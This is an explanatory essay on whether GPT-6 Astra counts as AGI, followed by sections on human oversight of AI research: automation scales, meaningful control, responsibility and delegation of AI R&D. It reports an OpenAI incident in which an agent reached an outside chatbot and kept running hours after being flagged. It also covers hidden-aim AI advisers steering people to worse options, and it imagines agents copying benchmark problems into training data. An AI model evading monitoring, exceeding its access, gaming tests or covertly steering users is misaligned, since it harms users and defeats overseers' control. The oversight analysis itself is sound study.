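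This is good evidence of general ability under Chollet's definition, which is based on how fast a system learns unfamiliar tasks. But the definition also counts everything the system practised beforehand. The number of actions measures only the experience Astra needed within a game, not what it had learned during OpenAI's largest training run. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, makes a similar objection in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than a person and learn much better.

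The games are also narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize acknowledges that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. When it launched the benchmark, ARC Prize said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the benchmark measures only one part of human intelligence. He was confident that people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" at which Astra fails.

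Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, followed in November by 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, Astra's successor. These scores presumably also come from harnesses suited to each company's model. Anyone who considers Astra AGI because of this benchmark should consider all four of these models AGI too. Some smaller models remain far behind, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 89% on the original ARC puzzles but only 2.82% on the interactive games.

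### Other tests of ability

Morris and colleagues' grid requires a "Competent AGI" to match the median skilled adult at most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Astra is far above that standard in some fields. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Its results elsewhere are harder to place on the grid because OpenAI's tables compare Astra with other models rather than skilled people. The consultancy Forrester nevertheless reached a verdict in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. That verdict is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing Astra with skilled people across a broad range of tasks.

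Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain definition is more demanding, and their website gives no score for Astra. The most uncertain domain is long-term memory storage, in which GPT-5 scored zero. Astra can keep notes during long coding projects and search its earlier work, an experimental feature at launch. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions". Brockman told Stratechery that whether a model stores memories in its weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns from people and adapts to their needs.

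Brockman is right that a definition of ability should not dictate the mechanism, since people use diaries too. The notes do have to work as well as memory, though, and testers could check this by giving Astra the memory tasks that GPT-5 failed. Perfect recall of a long document in one sitting would not be enough to show this.

Marcus replied to Huang by citing a different standard, a list of ten tasks that he and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet. They treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) lists tasks including laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Roytburg presents the list as making the standard of a well-educated adult concrete, but very few well-educated adults could write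 such a screenplay. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that Marcus had also helped develop the ten-domain definition. The first complaint is fair for the screenplay but much weaker for the film and the video game, which many teenagers could manage.

The AGI Society's comparison also shows that much of the testing had not been done. The Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the Turing test (also called the imitation game) and the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain. Other tests on the Society's list would need a robot. In the coffee test, for example, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee.

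The Society also discusses which system deserves credit for a proof that OpenAI published within days of the AGI claims. The proof concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could check. Under a definition that refers to a single system, the discovery does not count towards Astra. The plural "systems" in OpenAI's charter might allow both models to count together, but then it would be wrong to call Astra the AGI.

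### Economic work

Several of OpenAI's launch results are relevant to the economic definition in its charter. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer software, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test of computer use. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results show rapid improvement, but they do not measure what share of work Astra can do better than people. A benchmark designer may choose difficult tasks, so 41.4% on AutomationBench could correspond to a much larger or smaller share of the jobs in an office. The tables also omit GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark for comparing AI's output with that of professionals. A good score on GDPval would have been more relevant to the charter than 99.9% on a set of games. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the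 ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* also noted that one of the company's economic benchmarks was missing.

OpenAI's own table also gives reason to doubt that Astra should be singled out. On a broad index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. If Astra could do most economically valuable work, Fable 5.1 could probably do a similar share.

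Brockman particularly emphasized computer use. Many programs have no convenient way for other software to control them, so developers previously had to write a connector for each one, if they could do so at all. A model that reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program a person can. This extends the range of office work Astra can attempt, but not the range it can finish unaided, and it doesn't help with physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, but the published results still fall far short of showing that Astra can succeed in every other occupation.

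Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had recently asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. His experience is weak evidence about Astra, which is a different model.

Halperin also makes an argument based on interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and businesses that expect rapid growth want to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. His rule of thumb is that each percentage point of extra growth should add about one point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but they hardly moved when Astra came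 out. Halperin cites research by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases.

Interest rates, however, are a test of transformative AI, not AGI. Investors could believe that Astra outperforms most office workers and still expect companies to take decades to reorganise around it. They could also be wrong. Interest rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors did not expect explosive economic growth, but very weak evidence about what Astra can do.

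### Developing AI without people

Astra's launch included little evidence on this question. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said Astra was the company's first release for which earlier models had played a significant role in supervising the training. "Supervising" could cover anything from watching for failed machines to judging the new model's answers. Siegler considers this work arguably far more important than any declaration of AGI, if it continues and accelerates. But a definition based on recursive self-improvement depends on what Astra can contribute to its successor, and Clark's statement covers only what earlier models contributed to Astra.

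Brockman gave Stratechery a more detailed example from the design of Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip. A month before a deadline, a model had found some improvements to the design. The engineers had set up the design so that they could verify the changes, and they knew the changes were correct, but they did not understand them all. They decided to spend the month having the model find more improvements instead of studying the ones it had made. When they later read the changes, they found that many had been on their own list, but they would never have had time to make them. The model saved them a great deal of work, but the example is weaker evidence of research judgment, because people had already thought of many of the ideas.

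Brockman also said that some instructions OpenAI staff had painstakingly written for earlier models now make Astra perform worse. This is a small example of what Cotra calls supremacy, in which removing human input improves the result. This example involves only advice on how to do a task. Three days after the launch, OpenAI confirmed that people still chose its research priorities.

Therefore, no published evidence shows that Astra meets Anthropic's definition of full recursive self-improvement, and OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher was still a year and a half away. ARC Prize says it is exploring how future benchmarks could evaluate recursive self-improvement.

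### The case that AGI already exists

Some people think AGI arrived before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, made this case with Norvig in 2023, and he told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He thinks many people now wrongly expect AGI to be superhuman as well as general, although the two are independent. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at one narrow task. A month before Astra, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, suggested that society might have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it (Achiam and Jaffee 2026, *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam*).

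Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, suggested, half in jest, that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, basically met OpenAI's economic definition when it worked inside Anthropic's coding agent. This makes sense if one considers how many office tasks a person could do by writing software. But it depends on the model outperforming people at those tasks, and Opus 4.5 was much weaker than Astra.

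The most systematic argument that current language models already have general intelligence is in a February 2026 comment in Nature by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They hold that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind. No person is perfect or knows everything, and we judge other people to be intelligent from what they say and do. They argue for judging language models by the same standard.

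This is a good answer to Walsh. Failing at one trivial task would not show that Astra lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions does not show that people lack it. The comparison with people is less helpful for deciding which failures matter, because a model can have one ability without another that usually accompanies it in people. Someone who accepts the Nature argument could therefore call Astra generally intelligent and still refuse to let it run a project for a month.

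### Whether people could ever agree

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept, with art and democracy among his examples. People argue endlessly over what counts as a democracy because they disagree about what is valuable in one, and a dictionary cannot settle that. For Gallie, such a concept describes a valued achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably weigh differently. The concept's meaning can change with circumstances, and the people who use it know that others dispute their use.

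AGI fits much of this description. Calling a system AGI is usually praise and can attract investors. General ability has many parts, and the facts don't determine whether memory should count for a tenth of it or be required. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, made a related objection to OpenAI's charter. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what societies choose to reward, and that the charter's wording favours productivity over care or ethical judgement.

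However, Gallie also required that the competing uses derive from an original example whose authority everyone accepts. The nearest thing for AGI is the human mind, but people have disagreed since the term was first used about which features of the mind an AGI must share. Much of the disagreement is also ambiguity. If one person means a system with the abilities of an educated adult and another means a system that can build its own successor, they could stop arguing by using two names. Gallie's idea fits the disagreement that would remain, such as how much weight to give each human ability.

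### Whether to drop the term

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's main goal. They recommend more specific and more varied goals, with a larger role for people outside the field in choosing them. For instance, someone who wants AI to detect cancer earlier can make that the goal, and others can then ask whether the system works and whom it helps without deciding whether it is AGI.

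The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test was unmistakable and changed military planning at once. They see no comparable threshold of ability at which AI would suddenly transform the economy, because people and companies have to learn to use each new system. A definition based on ability therefore cannot be used to predict the effects, which have to occur before anyone can apply a definition based on them.

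The events of September 2026 mostly support them. Brockman told reporters that he had originally expected AGI to arrive in one big moment, but that it had come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Nvidia's shares fell by 2% on the first trading day after Huang's announcement.

But a threshold of ability did have immediate consequences that week. OpenAI had a written category called "critical" for models that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. It placed Astra in that category, added safeguards before the release, and restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to approved partners. The category was useful even without agreement on what intelligence means, because it described a fairly specific ability and OpenAI had decided in advance what to do about it.

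Defenders of the term AGI can reply that people could make it exact in the same way. "Adult" is vague, since nobody matures overnight, but the law can set the voting age at 18 and a different age for something else. Likewise, a forecaster can use the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, while a government worried about AI systems that build their own successors can write a rule about AI R&D. Each definition only has to suit its own purpose, and people can criticise it if it doesn't.

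This reply justifies exact definitions, but it is a weaker reason to call all of them AGI. Nobody concludes that someone is wise because they can vote at 18, but readers who see "AGI" in a headline would apply whichever definition they already had in mind. Siegler predicted that every headline about Astra would repeat Brockman's phrase about the AGI era, whatever qualifications came with it. Names such as "Automated Coder" are clumsier, but someone who hears one for the first time is likely to ask what it means.

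## What it means for a person to be in the loop

Whether AI can develop AI without people depends partly on what counts as a person being involved. A person is *in* the loop if she has to act before the system proceeds. She is *on* the loop if she watches and can intervene, but the system carries on when she does nothing. If no person does either, people are *out* of the loop. These terms became common in debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch used them in *Losing Humanity* (2012) to distinguish among weapons that fire only on a human command, weapons that a person can override, and weapons that need no human input.

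The terms describe a single decision fairly well, but most systems make many. A coding agent may need permission to delete a file but not to write one, so its user is in the loop for deletions and perhaps out of it for everything else. The terms also don't distinguish someone who studies each request from someone who approves it without paying much attention.

### Scales of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT, proposed a finer scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). They were working on remotely operated underwater vehicles, which need some independence because sound signals travel slowly through water and carry little information. Their scale has ten levels, given here roughly as Sheridan and two colleagues later restated them:

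| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
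| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

A person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. At level 7, the person finds out what happened when it is too late to prevent it, but may still be able to undo it.

The scale is easy to use for a simple machine, but it combines several questions. Levels 2 to 4 are about who comes up with the options, levels 5 and 6 are about permission to act, and levels 7 to 9 are about whether the person is told afterwards. A system that narrows a thousand options to one without showing the rest, then waits for approval, is at level 5. It clearly has a person in the loop, even though the computer has made most of the choice.

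Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this problem in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by dividing a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a different level. A system that manages a computing cluster might collect temperature readings and predict failures without human help, but only suggest which machines to switch off. The researchers were fairly comfortable with heavy automation of the first two functions if it was reliable, but more cautious about automating the choice of action when a mistake would be serious.

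Two recent scales deal specifically with AI. Morris and colleagues published one, an autonomy scale, alongside their levels of AGI. The other comes from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which the research organisation Epoch AI named after the US government's catalogue of occupations. Epoch AI divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one.

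| Level | Autonomy scale (Morris and colleagues) | Automation of an AI R&D task (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI: the person does everything | Not used: AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Tool: the person fully controls the task and automates routine parts | Marginal: AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Consultant: AI has a substantial role, but only when asked | Assists: AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; the person mostly drives and reviews everything |
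| 3 | Collaborator: person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Expert: AI drives the work; the person gives guidance and feedback or does some parts | Leads: AI does most of the task from a high-level request |
| 5 | Agent: AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous: little or no human involvement |

More capable models make the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one.

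Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call Epoch AI's ratings AL0 to AL5. Anthropic has used the same scale to describe its own research, so the exact wording of two of the ratings matters:

- "AI collaborates" (AL3) means "AI doing large chunks under close human direction", while the person "still makes calls and stitches things together".
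- "AI leads" (AL4) means AI "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask". The person "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs".

On Epoch AI's scale, an AI that "collaborates" is less independent than the word suggests, because it works under close direction, whereas a collaborator on the autonomy scale is an equal. "Leads" also means less than it does in ordinary speech, because a person still sets the task and approves the result. A company could truthfully say that AI leads all its research while people approve every output.

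At AL3, the researcher in the invented mathematics project might ask an agent to write the program that filters the new solutions. She would check it, ask for the change to the training software, check that, and put the pieces together herself. At AL4, she would ask the agent to find out whether examples of corrected mistakes help. The agent would train the three pairs of models and send her a report, and she would perhaps ask for one more comparison before accepting the conclusion.

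Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and averaging them can hide a line of research that is more automated than the rest. Suppose a company has ten lines of research of equal size, nine with every task at AL3 and one with every task at AL4. The average of 3.1 looks like close human direction everywhere, but in the tenth line AI does most of every step. Pistillo and colleagues recommend reporting such lines separately for this reason. The levels also describe individual tasks, so they do not show who chose the tasks or who can decide to release the finished model.

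### Four functions in one research project

Pistillo and colleagues use the word Handoff for the gradual delegation of AI R&D to AI agents. They divide it into three components: execution, review and decision-making. Execution is doing the work, and review is checking both the work and the behaviour of the agents that did it. Decision-making consists of direction-setting and authorization. Direction-setting means deciding which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorization means approving decisions that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if wrong, such as starting an expensive training run or weakening the monitoring of agents. Handoff is complete when people perform none of these functions.

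These functions are different from those of Parasuraman and his colleagues, who were describing the steps of one decision. Authorization alone includes all four of their steps, since someone has to gather the facts, interpret them, decide and act. In the mathematics project, the four functions of AI development might be divided like this:

| Function | In the mathematics project | Who does it | Where people are |
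|---|---|---|---|
| Direction-setting | Choosing three of a dozen ideas to test | An agent proposes three; the researcher can change them within a day | On the loop |
| Execution | Writing the code and training six small models | Agents | Out of the loop |
| Review | Reading the answers and looking for errors | Another AI model | Out of the loop |
| Authorization | Deciding whether to use the new text in the next large training run | A research manager has to sign | In the loop |

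No single level fits this project. Having a person make the most expensive decision might also make the arrangement look safer than it is.

The manager's decision depends on the other functions. In the original version of the story, the researcher discovered that benchmark problems had leaked into the training text and exaggerated the new models' lead. If the AI reviewer misses the leak, the manager sees only the exaggerated lead and has no reason to refuse, although she is free to. She also doesn't hear about the nine ideas that the agent left out, one of which might have been better.

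Anthropic found a simpler division of labour in its research on how customers use its coding agent, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This often works well for an ordinary website. In research, decisions about how to do the work can determine the answer, because whoever chooses the benchmark, the comparison group and the number of runs strongly influences which idea looks best, even if somebody else chose the question.

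### Being present and having control

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made a useful distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it tends to belong to whoever has the relevant information. A chief executive who knows little about a subject will usually accept the recommendation of the department that studied it. The manager in the mathematics project has formal authority over the training run, but much of the real authority lies with the agents that prepared the evidence. (Aghion and Tirole were writing about people in firms, but the argument needs only a gap in knowledge.)

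Chan and colleagues include the same requirement in their definition of oversight, which is understanding the R&D process and exercising informed control over it. Both parts are necessary, so someone who can cancel an experiment without knowing what it does has no oversight. They also distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight people actually achieve. For example, a company might employ excellent reviewers but give them no time for reviews.

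Automation can help people oversee AI development. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents leave detailed logs and that a company can monitor the agents continuously, which few human employees would tolerate. Agents can also take over routine work, giving researchers more time to check results. But researchers who stop doing the routine work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

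The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described that problem long before coding agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator's two main remaining jobs are to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.

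People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Taking over from the machine is harder still. It usually fails in unusual conditions, so the operator needs to be more skilled than before automation, yet skills fade without practice. The first operators of an automated plant may cope because they once ran it by hand, but their successors will not have that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

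She also noticed that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person, or takes more factors into account, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is odd to rely on human judgement to correct it.

Bainbridge's argument is weaker where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A person can test a password without knowing how someone guessed it, and a computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician could have written. Some AI research is also easy to check, such as whether a change makes a program run faster. But there is no quick test for whether a research question is promising, or whether researchers can learn anything about a large model from a small experiment.

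### A trial of experts working with an AI agent

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment to test what it describes as the usual assumption, that experts leave routine work to AI but keep the important judgements for themselves. Pistillo and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that human approval may not amount to a human decision.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin give the full account in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper from Anthropic. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each acted as lead analyst for an invented farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advice service for its members. The analyst had to estimate from farm data how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's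 board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To reach a recommendation, they had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). The analysts did not know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

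On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip had determined that side, so the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had had no influence. An option's chance of being chosen was 72 percentage points higher when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (roughly 86% against 14%). Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

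More than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Yet the participants remembered most of their decisions accurately.

The analysts could have done good work and still produced these results, because both options were defensible and it is reasonable to accept a good argument for one of them. The agent also seems to have prevented many errors. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An employer might well accept some loss of independence for these gains. But if many analysts use the same model and it favours yield per hectare, fifty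 apparently independent studies could all use that measure, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence than it looked.

The 86% figure also may not apply to authorization, because it covers choices of method. The decision closest to a manager's approval was the final recommendation. Assigning the agent a side raised the chance that participants recommended that side by only 17 points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069). With 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect or overestimated one.

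However, the agent could affect the recommendation without arguing about it. Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's assigned sides on the analytical decisions to predict whether each analyst would recommend extending the service. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This makes sense because a choice of method can move the estimate above or below the board's threshold. An approver could resist every argument an agent made about the final decision and still be following choices the agent had shaped earlier. This analysis was exploratory, not a planned main test, so it deserves less weight than the 86%. The researchers also registered the plan for the main tests only after 17 people had started, as KIberblick notes.

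Research experience, education and self-rated skill did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a smaller study with a more encouraging result for experts. Twenty professionals with different levels of data science skill used the same agent on a test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, though they finished less of the test.

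The two studies are compatible. Knowing statistics helps someone recognise an invalid calculation, but it doesn't help them notice an agent's influence when it recommends one valid method over another. Such influence can be harmful. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI advisers had a hidden aim of steering 233 members of the public towards worse options, such as an inferior fitness tracker. The steering raised the odds of preferring a worse option by a factor of roughly five to eight. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of decision.

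### Meaningful control and misplaced blame

Being present is not enough to give a person control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that would be enough. They adapted these from a theory of when people control their own actions, with weapons and self-driving cars in mind.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. In the mathematics project, people want a model that is better at mathematics. An agent that raised the benchmark score by copying the test problems into the training text would not be responding to that reason, so it would fail the condition even if a manager had given every required approval.

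The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others could legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. A company would fail this condition if its engineers understood the agents but thought only management was responsible for the consequences, while the managers accepted responsibility but did not understand the agents.

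Neither condition requires anyone to watch the system or approve its actions. A system could run without a person in the loop and still be under meaningful human control, if it reliably responded to the right reasons and the right sort of person was responsible for it. This is a strength of the account, since people happily use lifts without an attendant, but it also makes the account hard to apply to AI research. Someone has to establish that the agents track human reasons, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone also has to decide whose reasons should count when a company, its customers and the public want different things.

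People who have little control over an automated system are often wrongly blamed when it fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position and developed it most fully in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

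One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised, and they stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion concentrated on the pilots' mistakes. Those mistakes were real, but Bainbridge had described 26 years earlier how automation creates the conditions for them. Elish does not claim that operators are always innocent. An operator who ignored an obvious danger despite having good information, enough time and proper training deserves the blame.

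### Responsibility for starting a system

Some philosophers worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently independent machine does. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that the makers and users of a machine that learns may have too little control over its behaviour to be held responsible for it, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either.

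Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, tries to narrow the gap by going back to the moment when someone switches the machine on. He imagines a fully automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a button. One day a part is missing. Instead of halting, the robots change the design and build a car that nobody intended. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything. His argument runs roughly as follows:

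1. A computer program does nothing until something outside it starts it.
2. Once started, it cannot object. A person woken by an alarm can stay in bed, whereas the factory can only finish its cycle or fail.
3. Whatever the program does afterwards, however inventive, is therefore the execution of an input and not an action of its own.
4. The last relevant human choice was to press the button, so responsibility goes back to the person who pressed it.

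Calderonio applies this to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. He considers the commander morally to blame, even though the commander could not have predicted that particular death, because he could have left the weapon off and knew that a machine choosing its own targets might make errors.

Under this argument, someone who starts an agent and gives it access to a computing cluster can't blame the agent for whatever follows. Many scientists seem to take a similar view of their own work. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, holds that scientists who delegate a research task remain responsible for how it is done. Someone who gives a data analysis to an agent still needs to know which methods it used, which files it opened and whether others can reproduce the results.

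But pressing the button is a poor measure of how much responsibility someone has. The factory might belong to a company that hid a known fault from its staff. The person at the button could be a new employee following instructions, and holding her responsible for the strange car because she touched it last would make her a clear example of a moral crumple zone. Calderonio concedes that attributing the whole outcome to her "may be too much". If her responsibility depends on what she knew, what she could have foreseen and whether she had a real choice, then those facts matter more than the button press, and the same considerations apply equally to the designers and to anyone who could have stopped the machine later.

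Agents that start other agents make the problem worse. A researcher might launch one agent in March that, by June, has launched hundreds of others to work on questions she had not thought of. Calderonio could correctly reply that a human still started the chain, which identifies someone to question first. But it would be strange to hold her as responsible for the four-hundredth experiment as for the first, which she specified. It seems better to say that a person who starts a system takes on a duty of care, which grows with the power she gives it and the difficulty of stopping it, and that other people can have duties too.

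### An approver, an engineer with a stop button and an absent executive

Suppose a manager has approved all 1,000 experiments that AI agents proposed over a year. She is in the loop, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and her record could mean that every proposal was good. If each proposal had a 1 in 100 chance of being bad, the chance that all 1,000 were good would be about 1 in 23,000, so she would almost certainly have approved some bad ones. If the chance was only 1 in 10,000, there were probably no bad proposals to refuse. Her power to refuse may also improve the proposals before they reach her, as a strict editor's reputation may improve what writers submit.

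A manager's approval record alone cannot show whether she controls anything beyond the timing. Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing this by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the approver rejects. American airport security tests luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their screens. A manager who caught nearly all the planted flaws would have real control, even if she had never refused a genuine proposal.

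A reviewer is responsible for approving a proposal if she had the time and information to examine it. If she has an hour for each proposal and spends it on something else, the fault is largely hers. If the company sends her 200 in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, and the company is responsible for a check it should have known could not work, though she might still have a duty to say so.

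The engineer with a stop button is instead on the loop. When an alarm goes off because an agent is behaving strangely, she has three minutes to understand the behavior before the agent finishes. She has no influence over what the agent was trying to do, and three minutes is probably too short to find out. She can only decide whether it continues. That may be enough if little is lost by stopping. In the mathematics project, an engineer could restart an interrupted run from a saved copy, so she could safely stop it first and investigate afterwards. But if the agent is halfway through sending confidential data to an outside server, part of the harm has already happened. And if stopping would waste a month of computing, she will be tempted to wait for more information until the three minutes are up.

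An agent can keep running for hours even when a person responds quickly to an alert. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end until two and a half hours after that. The agent had used an internet address system to reach an outside chatbot. Pistillo and colleagues call such a delay a window of temporary, unintentional Handoff, because the agent can keep working during it.

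The engineer is responsible for using the button according to a sensible rule, such as stopping whenever she cannot explain the alarm. She should not be blamed for failing to diagnose in three minutes what might take a specialist a day. The company has to provide the rule, make stopping safe, and avoid punishing her for false alarms. If it tells her to keep expensive runs going and then blames her when one causes damage, it has put her in a moral crumple zone.

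Suppose an executive tells a group of agents to improve a model's mathematics, gives them a budget, and sees nothing afterwards. She sets the direction and authorizes the work once, and is then out of the loop. Calderonio's argument fits her best, because she chose the goal, chose when to start, and chose not to look.

How much she controls depends on what she arranged beforehand. She could ask only for a higher benchmark score and give the agents every permission they request. Or she could forbid the use of benchmark problems in training, limit the agents to 5% of the company's computing power, set the project to end automatically after two weeks, and deny them access to the tests used to judge the result. She sees equally little in both cases, but in the second her decisions still constrain the agents on the last day.

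If the agents in the careless version copy the benchmark into the training text, the executive is responsible, because this is a well-known failure and she did nothing to prevent it. If they do it in the careful version by exploiting a flaw that the developers concealed from her, the developers bear most of the responsibility. Her instructions also cannot cover problems she never thought of. The engineer might notice such a problem while it was happening, but the executive would learn of it only from the results or from the people they harmed.

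## How much of AI development has been delegated to AI

By late 2026, AI agents wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies and did most of the monitoring of other agents. People still chose the main research questions and approved the most consequential decisions. Each company measures something different, so a more exact account is hard to give. The main published sources are Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) and two OpenAI reports from September and November.

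### Writing code and running experiments

At Anthropic, the usual measure is the share of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase) that Claude wrote. This share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent in February 2025. By May 2026 it was above 80%, according to Anthropic. By November it was above 90%, according to a company statement that Pistillo and colleagues quote.

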